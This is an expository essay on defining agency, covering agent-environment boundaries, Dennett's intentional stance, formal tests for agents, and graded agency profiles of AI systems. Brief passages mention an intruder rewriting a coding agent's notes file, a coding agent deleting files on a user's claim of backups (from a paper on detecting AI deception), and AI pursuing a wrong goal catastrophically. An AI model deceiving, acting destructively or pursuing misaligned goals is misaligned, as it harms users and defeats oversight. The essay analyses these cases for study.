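Engineers usually put the boundary where it is convenient. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) worked out what depends on that choice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. For example, a program that plays video games commonly shrinks each screen image before its neural network processes it. The shrinking can be counted as part of either the agent or the environment.

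A small game, adapted from one of Jiang's examples, shows the effect. The player goes through the left or right door and finds a card with one or two tiny dots. Button A wins if there is one dot, and button B wins if there are two. The card has one dot 90% of the time behind the left door and 60% of the time behind the right. When the program shrinks the image, both kinds of card turn into the same grey blur.

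If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the environment provides the full image. The best policy is then to count the dots and press the matching button, which always wins, whichever door the player chooses. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, the agent receives only a blur, and the best policy is to go left and press A, which wins 90% of the time. Moving the boundary changes both the optimal policy and the best possible score, though the game and the machine stay the same. A program that always goes left and presses A wins 90% of its games under either description. Jiang makes the general point that the optimal policy depends on the boundary, but the average score of a fixed policy from the start of the game does not.

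Whether an agent is rational also depends on where its boundary is drawn, because rationality depends on what the agent has perceived. The program that goes left and presses A is perfectly rational if it perceives a blur, but not if it perceives the full image, because then it ignores the dots and needlessly loses a tenth of its games. People who judge agents by bounded rationality could avoid this disagreement by counting blurry perception as one of the program's limits, but they would still have to decide what else counts as a limit.

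Some boundaries between agent and environment set an impossible standard. In a computer game, chance events come from a random-number generator. If the generator's state counts as part of what the agent receives, nothing in the game is random, and the best policy is that of a player who knows everything that will happen. Jiang points out that no realistic agent could observe the generator's state.

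Simon moved the agent's boundary inward by treating a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. He had argued that the ant is simple, and he proposed that human thinking is simple too, with most of its apparent complexity coming from the environment. Treating memory as part of the environment allowed him to reconcile this proposal with how much people know. On this view, an experienced physician and a new student might be much the same thinker with different memories.

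### Candidates within a coding agent

One could draw a coding agent's boundary around the model's *weights* (the numbers set by training), a single call to the model, the model with its scaffold, or a group of such agents.

| Candidate | What it senses | What it does | What it pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing | Nothing until a computer runs them | Nothing, though they store tendencies from training |
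| One model call | One prompt | Returns one piece of text | At most, a good reply |
| The model with its scaffold | Files, error messages, test results | Edits files and runs commands | A passing test |
| A group of agents | Whatever its members read from outside the group | Whatever its members do to the project | A common goal, if their work is organised around one |

The weights are the easiest to rule out as an agent, because they are just a file. A single call to a language model is less clear. The model produces text a fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. If the agent is only the step that picks each fragment, and the text so far counts as environment, as Simon's treatment of memory would allow, then the model's output does affect its later input. But nothing new arrives from outside during the call, so the model gets no feedback on whether any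 code it writes works.

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) exclude single calls for a similar reason. They define an agent as a system that perceives, tracks its state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback in a continuing loop around a task. They treat a language-model agent as the model plus its "harness", their word for the scaffold. The model proposes actions, while the harness determines what the model can observe, which actions are available, what gets stored and how errors are revealed. They cite SWE-agent, an earlier project in which a better interface substantially improved a coding agent's results with the same model.

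The model and scaffold can therefore form an agent even if neither is one alone. The scaffold has no way to choose a command without the model, and the model can output a command to run the tests but never receives the results unless the scaffold returns them.

It is less clear where the scaffold ends. A coding agent may keep notes in a file in the project folder, and that file could count as part of its memory or part of its environment. The choice doesn't affect how well the agent works, but it affects how people describe a problem. For example, an intruder who rewrites the notes has altered the agent if the file is part of its memory, but has deceived the agent if the file is part of its environment.

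### Wholes and parts

When agents work in groups, it can also be unclear how many there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself. They consult another company's AI and send a cluster of small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. One could count the assistant and its copies as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

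Arbel and colleagues want the law to count AI agents by their goals, because a penalty can deter an AI only if it sets back the goals of whatever is penalized. But a goal does not reliably belong to one model, copy or conversation. A cluster of AIs may share a goal, or its members may compete. Counting machines does not help either, because a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

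Arbel and colleagues' solution is a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AIs, that would hold money and computing power. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with other AIs that had the same goals, because companies that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to pursue coherent goals, even if some of the AIs working in them do not share those goals. No one has tested this prediction on such a company, but ordinary firms suggest that it is possible, since a car factory can pursue sales even if its cleaners do not care how many cars it sells.

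A group may also have abilities that its members lack. Miehling and colleagues argued in 2025 that a language model learns which responses tend to go with which prompts, but does not understand what its actions cause. They think a group of such models could still reason about causes by interacting. For example, one agent might propose a change to a program, another might make it, and a third might compare the results before and after. Their description of single models may be out of date, but when several agents share an experiment, it is still the group as a whole that carries it out.

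Agents can also make up a whole that is not an agent. Suppose two users set coding agents to work on the same website, one to remove an advertisement from the home page and the other to keep it there. Each agent keeps undoing the other's work and looks for another way when something blocks it. Although each agent has a goal, the pair has none of its own. If one user withdrew the request, the editing would stop, and neither agent would try to restart it. One could still say the pair's goal is to keep editing the page, but only in the way that one can invent a utility function for a stuck heater.

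A system and its parts can all be agents. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that lives in a computer's file system. One part wanders around the system, others compress files or back them up, and another puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. They count each of these parts as an agent, and Sumpy as both an agent and a multi-agent system. They add that an agent's subroutines need not be agents, so one has to check each candidate separately.

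### Services inside the boundary

Whether a group forms one agent is a different question from whether it provides a service. The two agents fighting over the advertisement may each serve their users faithfully without forming an agent together. A well-organised group could still form one agent while improving a program that nobody has used for years.

The two questions are easy to confuse because moving the boundary can change what counts as a service. Suppose one coding agent writes code and another reviews it. If we draw the boundary around the reviewer alone, it provides a service to the writer, which is a system-level property of the reviewer. If we draw the boundary around both agents, the same review is part of how the group decides which code to keep, so it belongs to an agent-level property of the group.

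One therefore has to fix the boundary between the agent and its environment before sorting properties into agent-level and system-level. The argument about removing the beneficiary then works as before.

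## The observer: is agency in the system or in the description?

Before calling a system an agent, an observer has to choose where to draw the system's boundary, which goals to consider, and how much of the mechanism to describe. If the verdict changes with these choices, agency may seem to belong to the description and not to the system.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting the next move of a chess-playing computer.

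Somebody who takes the *physical stance* predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. They could in principle trace the electrical signals through the circuits to work out its next move, but this would take impractically long. The physical stance is more useful when something breaks, since anyone can predict that a flooded computer will not play.

An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes that each part works as designed. If the observer has the program, they can work out the next move from its instructions without knowing what the circuits are made of. People take the same stance toward an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the time they set.

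The *intentional stance*, which MacDermott and colleagues turned into a measure of goal-directedness, also assumes that the design is good. The observer asks which move would best help a chess computer win, given the information it has, and predicts that move. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

Dennett saw no conflict between the stances. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. He called the choice of stance pragmatic, and wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behavior.

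*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that describing something as an agent does not make it one. In Dennett's intentional strategy, an observer credits a system with the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been able to learn, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and then works out what it would be sensible for the system to do. If this strategy predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in volume, the system is a believer in the fullest sense. Astrology is also a popular strategy for predicting people, but unlike the intentional strategy it succeeds only by luck, so nobody is an "astrological system". For Dennett, belief is therefore objective, although only someone who uses the intentional strategy can detect it.

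Dennett applies the intentional strategy to clams and thermostats as well as people. He says that clams keep their shells shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and that thermostats turn off the boiler when they come to believe the room is warm enough. An electrician even told him that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Lightning is a weak case because the strategy yields only one or two predictions about it, compared with dozens in an afternoon about a colleague.

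### Patterns that observers find

Some observers might not need the strategy at all. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by tracking particles, without treating any trader as having beliefs. If traders have beliefs only for observers who can't do the physics, those beliefs might seem to be a product of our limitations. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something.

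Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains what kind of thing they would miss, using printed pictures of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture of five black bars takes far fewer, because a short rule generates it: in each of ten rows, print ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. A little noise does not destroy the pattern. If nine dots are the wrong colour, the sender can send the rule and a list of exceptions, which adds about 10 bits per exception, or 90 in total. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, a good code still needs only about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the rule saves no bits.

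On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anyone has found that description. Observers can differ in which patterns they notice, as when expert chess players see order in a position where beginners see scattered pieces. But a random picture can't be compressed, no matter who looks at it.

Beliefs and desires could be patterns of the same kind. Dennett considers a chess program built inside the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which gliders move. Anyone who knows the grid's rule can calculate every cell exactly, but to find the next chess move they would have to calculate a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realises that the cells run a chess program can work out White's best move in their head and predict that the program will play it. This prediction may fail, because the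 program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less work. An observer who only calculated cells would never notice that many different arrangements all lead to a move that saves the queen.

Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown, two characters in *Real Patterns*, bet £1 at a time at even odds on what a system will do next. Jones uses a simple description that is right 75% of the time. Brown's is right 95% of the time but takes twice as long to apply. While Jones makes 100 bets and comes out £50 ahead, Brown makes 50 and comes out £45 ahead. Both have found a real pattern, and which pattern is more useful depends on how much harm mistakes do and how much effort calculation takes.

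The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the difference, because rival accounts can make different predictions. In his example, Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella differently and predict her behavior equally well over the years, but disagree about what she will do when she faces an important decision. If Brown is right, Jones can treat the wrong prediction as one of the errors that any simple description makes, as Brown has done with earlier wrong predictions. Dennett held that in such a case there is no deeper fact about which account describes Ella's real beliefs.

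This concession is limited, because Jones and Brown both treat Ella as an agent and both predict her behavior much better than chance by doing so. Crediting her with beliefs therefore works, even though exactly what she believes remains open.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the idea of stances into a calculation that a computer can do. The observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then compares the hypothesis that it is a *device*, whose inputs determine its outputs directly through a rule, with the hypothesis that it is an *agent*, whose outputs follow from its attempt to reach a goal.

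The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal the system might have, so each hypothesis is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many possibilities. With *x* for the inputs so far and *y* for the outputs:

P(*y* | *x*, device) = Σ over devices *d* of *w*(*d*) × P(*y* | *x*, *d*)

P(*y* | *x*, agent) = Σ over goals *u* of *w*(*u*) × P(*y* | *x*, *u*)

The weights *w* say how plausible each device or goal was beforehand. The hypotheses "device" and "agent" each start with a probability of ½, so Bayes' rule gives

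P(agent | *x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*, agent) ÷ [P(*y* | *x*, agent) + P(*y* | *x*, device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one square at a time. A device in this world reacts only to what is directly ahead (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons) and to its own last move, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations. In each situation, the observer starts by giving all four moves the same chance, then updates those chances based on what the triangle does. If the triangle always makes the same move in a situation, the observer gives that move a chance of 1/4, then 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

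An agent in this world wants to reach one of the balloons, and the four goals have equal weight. At each step it makes a best move towards its balloon with a certain probability and a worse move otherwise. The observer averages over all values of that probability.

For example, the triangle takes 20 more steps down an empty corridor, each of which is the only best move towards the red balloon and a wrong move for the other three. The device mixture gives this walk a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × … × 20/23, or 1/1,771. The agent mixture gives it 1/4 for the red balloon times 1/21 for making 20 best moves in a row, or 1/84. The odds are therefore about 21 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

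Each experimental result is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of a probability. A lower number means the hypothesis explains the movement better.

| Movement | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
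| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The odds between two descriptions are *e* raised to the difference between their numbers. For the straight route, that is *e*^(18.16 − 11.31) = *e*^6.85, or about 940 to 1 for "agent". The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but its odds for "agent" are even higher, at about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighed the detours. A system can therefore count as an agent on this test without being very efficient.

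A simple rule, to turn right when there is a wall ahead, explains the path of the triangle that followed walls without attributing a goal to it, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

The method has no option for "neither", which is a problem when movement is random. It gives odds of about 12 to 1 for "device", even though assigning every move a probability of 1 in 4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis.

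The observer's influence is clearest in a further case, where the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The device hypothesis scored 64.49. For the same moves, the agent hypothesis scored 30.30 when the observer's model of an agent allowed occasional changes of goal, making the odds about 700 trillion to 1 for "agent". It scored 92.14 when the model allowed only one goal, which would make the odds about a trillion to 1 for "device".

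An observer who had tried all three models would still have reason to prefer the one that allowed changes of goal, because it gave the actual moves a far higher probability than either alternative.

The result also depends on the observer's list of possible goals. If the observer of the corridor walk had started with 1,000 equally weighted goals instead of four, and only one of them fitted, the probability of the walk under the agent hypothesis would fall to 1/21,000, and the odds would become about 12 to 1 for "device".

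The experimenters supplied the triangle's moves, so the odds of 940 to 1 are better understood as odds about whatever process selected those moves, which here included a person. They cannot mean that the triangle was an agent by itself.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a general version of the test that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. But a device's program could contain a general planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the planner's length to the description. They therefore consider a version that also penalises programs for running slowly. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, and everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving less weight to goals. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would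 have to choose these penalties.

### The Go-playing network

The intentional stance can suit even a system that reacts directly to its inputs. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing the network as a device would mostly mean listing its weights, a long series of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only a few words, "it wants to win at Go".

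They contrast it with a falling stone and a thermostat. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, so physics gives a better explanation. For the thermostat, "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature", so the thermostat is a borderline case.

The short description of the network, "It wants to win", predicts the next move only for an observer who can work out which moves are good. Dennett noted in 1971 that an opponent who plays worse than a chess computer may be unable to find its best move. A beginner can predict that the network will win but can say little about where it will play. An engineer with a copy of the weights can run the copy and get the exact probability of every move without knowing the aim of the game.

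The two descriptions also lead to different predictions about unusual games. A trained network would keep taking territory even under rules that rewarded having less. The engineer could predict this from the copy, while someone relying on "it wants to win" might expect the network to start giving territory away.

A careful user of the intentional stance could avoid the mistake. The network's input contains nothing about the rules, so the observer could credit it with a false belief that the old rules still apply. But the network would keep losing for a thousand games, and the observer would have to add that it never learns from defeat. Each addition makes the description longer and leaves the goal explaining less of the network's behavior. "It wants to win" is an excellent summary for predicting play in an ordinary game, but it is a poor guide to what will happen if the rules change.

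### A reading for every system

Later work has shown that a goal and a set of beliefs can be fitted to a system under weak conditions. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask when an observer can consistently describe a system as doing its best. The observer supplies an imagined environment to represent the system's beliefs and a success signal to represent its goal. The system need not be able to detect this signal. The description fits if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

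Every system has such a description, because the observer can build the system's behaviour into it, as a utility function can be written to reward whatever a system does. The observer says the system believes that a single departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of success. If the system never acts at random, this belief makes its policy the only best one. A policy that sometimes acts at random cannot be the only best one, because it mixes several non-random policies that would do equally well. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the proofs.

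McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say it challenges attempts to detect agents from their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. If every non-random policy is the best one for something, being best for something cannot be what makes a system an agent.

The challenge can probably be met. The calculation for agents and devices measures how probable the behaviour is under a weighted set of goals, rather than whether some goal fits. The belief that any other move means ruin has to specify every move, so an observer who favours short descriptions will give it very little weight. McGregor and colleagues themselves doubt that such a belief would often help to explain a real agent. They say that their framework cannot yet rank descriptions, and suspect that ranking them involves limits on what a system can remember and compute.

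Even a sensible description can attribute surprising beliefs to a system. Suppose a ship's crew needs to get at least one distress call through and cannot hear any replies. Their first call has a 90% chance of getting through. For the second, channel A will work only if the first call got through, and channel B only if it didn't. The crew should use channel B, because a second call matters only if the first one failed. An observer could therefore describe them as certain that the first call failed, although the evidence puts the chance of that at 10%. In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, an observer can always update the beliefs attributed to a system as if it had not yet succeeded, provided that nothing limits its memory or computation. Those beliefs then partly reflect the system's goal.

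Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If a system keeps something within limits, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them according to what it senses.

The construction starts with a set of pairs, each containing a system state and an environment state. Every pair must be within the limits and must lead to another pair in the set. When the system is in a given state, the observer says the system believes that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state. If the set pairs "heater on" with temperatures from 19 to 21 degrees, a thermostat whose heater is on "believes" that the room's temperature is in that range.

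The theorem also applies to doorstops. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief that the door is where it should be and will stay there never changes. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They mention numerical measures as one way to decide that some interpretations are better than others. A natural candidate would be how much a system's supposed beliefs vary with its state.

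### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the most general case for the observer's importance. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, the set of choices an observer has to make before judging whether a system is an agent. They divide agency into four properties, based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

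An agent needs a boundary, and there is often more than one plausible place to draw it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Jiang's work shows that moving the boundary can change which policy is best. But two observers who draw different boundaries are describing different systems, so they don't necessarily disagree. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and point out that their argument also relies on the other properties.

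An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball gets its energy from the ball. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who say that their method of finding agents depends on which variables the observer includes. In some cases, though not necessarily all, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not. The disagreement may end when an observer adds a missing variable, and an incomplete description does not make agency a matter of opinion.

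The claim about goals is harder to answer. As with the stuck heater, any behaviour fits some goal, and even a rock's behaviour fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. Two observers could agree on the boundary, the variables and everything the system does, but reach different verdicts because they use different principles.

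Finally, an agent has to adapt. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues conclude that adaptivity depends on which changes the observer considers meaningful. This looks more like an ambiguity in the word "adaptive". A thermostat responds to temperature but never changes its rule, and observers who specify which kind of change they mean no longer disagree about whether it adapts.

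Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define frames mathematically or prove that agency depends on them, and recommend both as next steps. Their argument makes it hard to deny that an observer has to choose a frame, but it does not show that reasonable frames usually give different answers.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the choices in a frame arbitrary. They are right if they mean only that the system doesn't determine which choices the observer makes. But a quantity can depend on a choice even when some choices are better than others.

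Velocity is relative, yet nobody considers it a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Once an observer names the frame, their measurement of the speed can be right or wrong. Speeds can also be converted from one frame to another, and observers in every frame agree about whether the passenger reaches the front of the train.

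The comparison with velocity is imperfect, because nobody has an equivalent rule for converting verdicts about agency between frames. But unlike the train and the track, frames for agency differ in how well they predict. Three observers might watch a working thermostat through 100 readings, half below 20 degrees and half above. An observer who assumes that it aims at 20 degrees predicts all 100 actions correctly. One who assumes that it wants the hottest possible room gets 50 right. One who says that it has no preferences can only guess, and should also expect to get about 50 right. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle for choosing frames.

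Predictive power cannot always decide between two descriptions of a system. "It aims at 20 degrees" and "it switches on below 20" predict the same 100 actions, so these readings cannot show whether a goal or a rule describes the thermostat better. Observers also have to decide which situations to test and how heavily to penalise a complicated description. An engineer who will replace the heater with a cooling unit has good reason to test that change, while the family who live in the house may not care about it. These choices depend on people's purposes, but some are plainly wrong for a given purpose.

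Other recent writers take a similar middle position. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) measures agenthood relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It denies that this dependence is an "arbitrary observer effect", because the choices help to specify what is under study, and its comparisons hold them fixed. Virgo and colleagues write that an observer supplies a system's goal, and different observers may supply different goals, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system.

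Observers can also be mistaken, which would be impossible if describing a system as an agent were enough to make it one. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, mostly turned users' statements back into questions, yet some users felt that it understood them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such impressions can come from an observer's habits of interpretation rather than from what the system can do. It cites the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who observe that the impression quickly disappears with ELIZA but not with language models. A lasting impression doesn't prove agency. But people who expect ELIZA to understand them soon find that their predictions fail, and that kind of evidence should count.

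*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds that the intentional stance often helps in predicting what language models will do, but is sometimes much harder to apply to them than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user tells a coding agent that every file has a backup and the agent then deletes some files, it may have believed the user or it may have been playing along. Both explanations predict the deletion, so an observer would need another situation to choose between them, such as one where the agent discovers that the backup folder is empty.

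### Predicting what has not happened yet

The intentional stance may also be weakest where people most want to use it, in arguments about the risks of AI. In an online discussion of Dennett's work, Rohin Shah largely accepted the stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but not as a foundation for these arguments. They say that an AI system might do something new and catastrophic because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If calling the system an agent means only that the intentional strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, the evidence for that comes from situations people have already observed, none of which involved human extinction. Shah thought one would need some other reason to expect the strategy to keep working, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism, trends in the behaviour of similar systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

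The reply was that an observer can hold the description to a higher standard by requiring it to predict behaviour in situations unlike those seen so far. Meeting this standard requires assumptions about how the system works inside. These assumptions explain why the intentional description would keep working, but they do not replace it as an account of what "agent" means.

Shah and the reply agree on the main practical point, that a record of successful predictions does not show how far one can extend them. The same is true of the design stance. Dennett observes that it predicts an alarm clock's behavior well until someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

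Another doubt is whether the intentional stance explains the behaviour it predicts. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) prefers agent determinism because that approach tries to explain how an action begins. It objects that interpretations based on the intentional stance may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

Dennett had argued in 1991 that a predictive pattern of this kind is already a causal one. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning affects the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. Anyone can test this by altering the sign, without knowing what happens in readers' brains. But to predict how well the sign would work in a third city, the owner would have to find out whether people there read English.

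## Degrees of agency, and the criteria applied to present systems

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent often want a yes or no answer about properties that come in degrees. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that strict and loose definitions both fail for this reason. The strict definition, from Donald Davidson, requires an action to be intentional and caused in the right way by beliefs and desires. Longin thinks no present AI system meets it. He thinks every AI system meets the loose definition, from Barandiaran and colleagues, because each is programmed to pursue some goal. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that a programmed goal is not the system's own. But if Longin is right, neither definition can distinguish a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot.

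*Active Inference* (2026) looks for a similar middle way between Wooldridge and Jennings's (1995) weak notion of agency and their stronger one, which adds states such as belief, obligation and emotion. Other writers score each system on several dimensions rather than rely on a single decisive criterion.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency as a profile with five parts:

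- *Goal-directedness*: the system aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs it. At a higher level, it works out how valuable the possible outcomes are, instead of repeating whatever has paid off before.
- *Autonomy*: it can start acting without a prompt. At a higher level, it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world directly, without a person acting on its output.
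- *Planning*: it pursues long-term goals, and has learned that some outcomes are worth having because they lead to others.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons. It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

An entity can score high on some of these criteria and low on others. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have little efficacy but score high on all the other criteria. A language model without a scaffold has neither autonomy nor efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and returns only text.

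Dung argues that a system with no goals at all is not an agent, whatever the rest of its profile. A robot that moves at random starts and carries out its movements without help, but it is not an agent because those movements serve no goal. A pocket calculator also fails, because it does not keep seeking out any particular state. Dung does credit sufficiently complex language models with the goal of predicting text accurately, so even a model without a scaffold would count as a minimal agent.

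### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, on a scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly to goals that it generates for itself. Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to every cognitive task that people can do. Efficacy combines how much control a system has over its environment with how much that environment matters to people. They scored four systems:

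| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both language models are old now, but the scores still show why it can be hard to say which of two systems has more agency. Dung proposes that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Applied to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, this rule ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It does not rank the other three pairs. For example, the car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

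Adding up the levels would produce a full ranking, with the car on 14 and Claude on 13, but the order depends on the weights chosen. Nobody has shown that a step in autonomy is worth the same as a step in generality. Doubling the weight of generality ties them at 16, and tripling it puts Claude ahead by 19 to 18.

 

Efficacy differs in kind from the other dimensions because its level depends on whether the environment is physical or simulated. The car gets level 4, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign to intermediate control over a physical environment. The same driving software with the same degree of control over a simulated city would get level 2, although it would choose its turns in the same way. Autonomy also depends partly on circumstances outside the system. AlphaGo gets only level 3 partly because people start and end its games and handle the tournament rules. If the organisers automated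 those jobs, its autonomy might rise without any change in its play.

### Bent's minimum requirements

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent sets three conditions that a system must meet before it is graded on agency. It must have environmental impact, meaning that its actions alter its surroundings in a meaningful and lasting way. It must show goal-directed behaviour, planning several steps and adapting its goals to circumstances. It must also have state awareness, meaning that it keeps a picture of its environment between interactions, updates it and uses it in decisions.

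Bent then grades agents as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (using memory to operate consistently over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is intermediate in autonomy, and also in temporal coherence because it stores a map and a cleaning history. It is at the threshold level for interaction and goals, and weakest at learning, since it cannot improve with experience.

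Bent denies that static expert systems are agents partly because they do not learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner does not learn either. A better reason for excluding MYCIN is that it changed nothing in its environment by itself. The planning requirement is also demanding, because it rules out purely reactive systems. This would exclude Brooks's robots, whose simple behaviours respond directly to their sensors.

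The dimensions in the three accounts can be sorted as follows:

| Account | Agent-level | System-level | Partly each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, planning, intentionality | Efficacy | |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, generality | Efficacy | Autonomy |
| Bent's minimum | Goal-directed behaviour, state awareness | Environmental impact | |
| Bent's graded dimensions | Goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy | | Environmental interaction |

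People test generality by counting the tasks a system can do, but it is a property of the system's policy because it describes the range of tasks the system *would* manage if someone set them. Bent's environmental interaction is partly agent-level and partly system-level because it covers both how cleverly a system combines actions and which actions its surroundings allow.

None of the system-level entries requires anybody to benefit.

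All three accounts also agree that a system without goals has no agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rule out an entity that cannot influence an environment. The claim that no single criterion should decide therefore holds for how much agency a system has, and of what kind, but not for whether it has any.

### Definitions from 2026

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that two leading AI companies still define agents differently. OpenAI calls them "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes serving a user part of the definition. Anthropic defines them by how they work, as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

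Foster defines an agent by four components: a goal, a memory, an interface to an environment, and a *policy generator*, which works out courses of action while the agent is running. The policy generator narrows the definition most. Foster excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps other software in a desired state, because it applies corrections that a developer wrote in advance. A thermostat would fail for the same reason.

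Planning programs are a harder case for Foster, because they also work out what to do as they run. A quarter-century ago, a program called the Remote Agent made plans for a spacecraft in response to its goals and changing conditions. Foster answers that such planners search a model of the world that engineers wrote beforehand, while agents built on language models have to discover what a tool does or whether an action is reversible. The difference is real, but Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generation and reserves "agency" for the far end. That threshold suits an argument about what new software needs from computer science, but a biologist studying worms would have no reason to use it.

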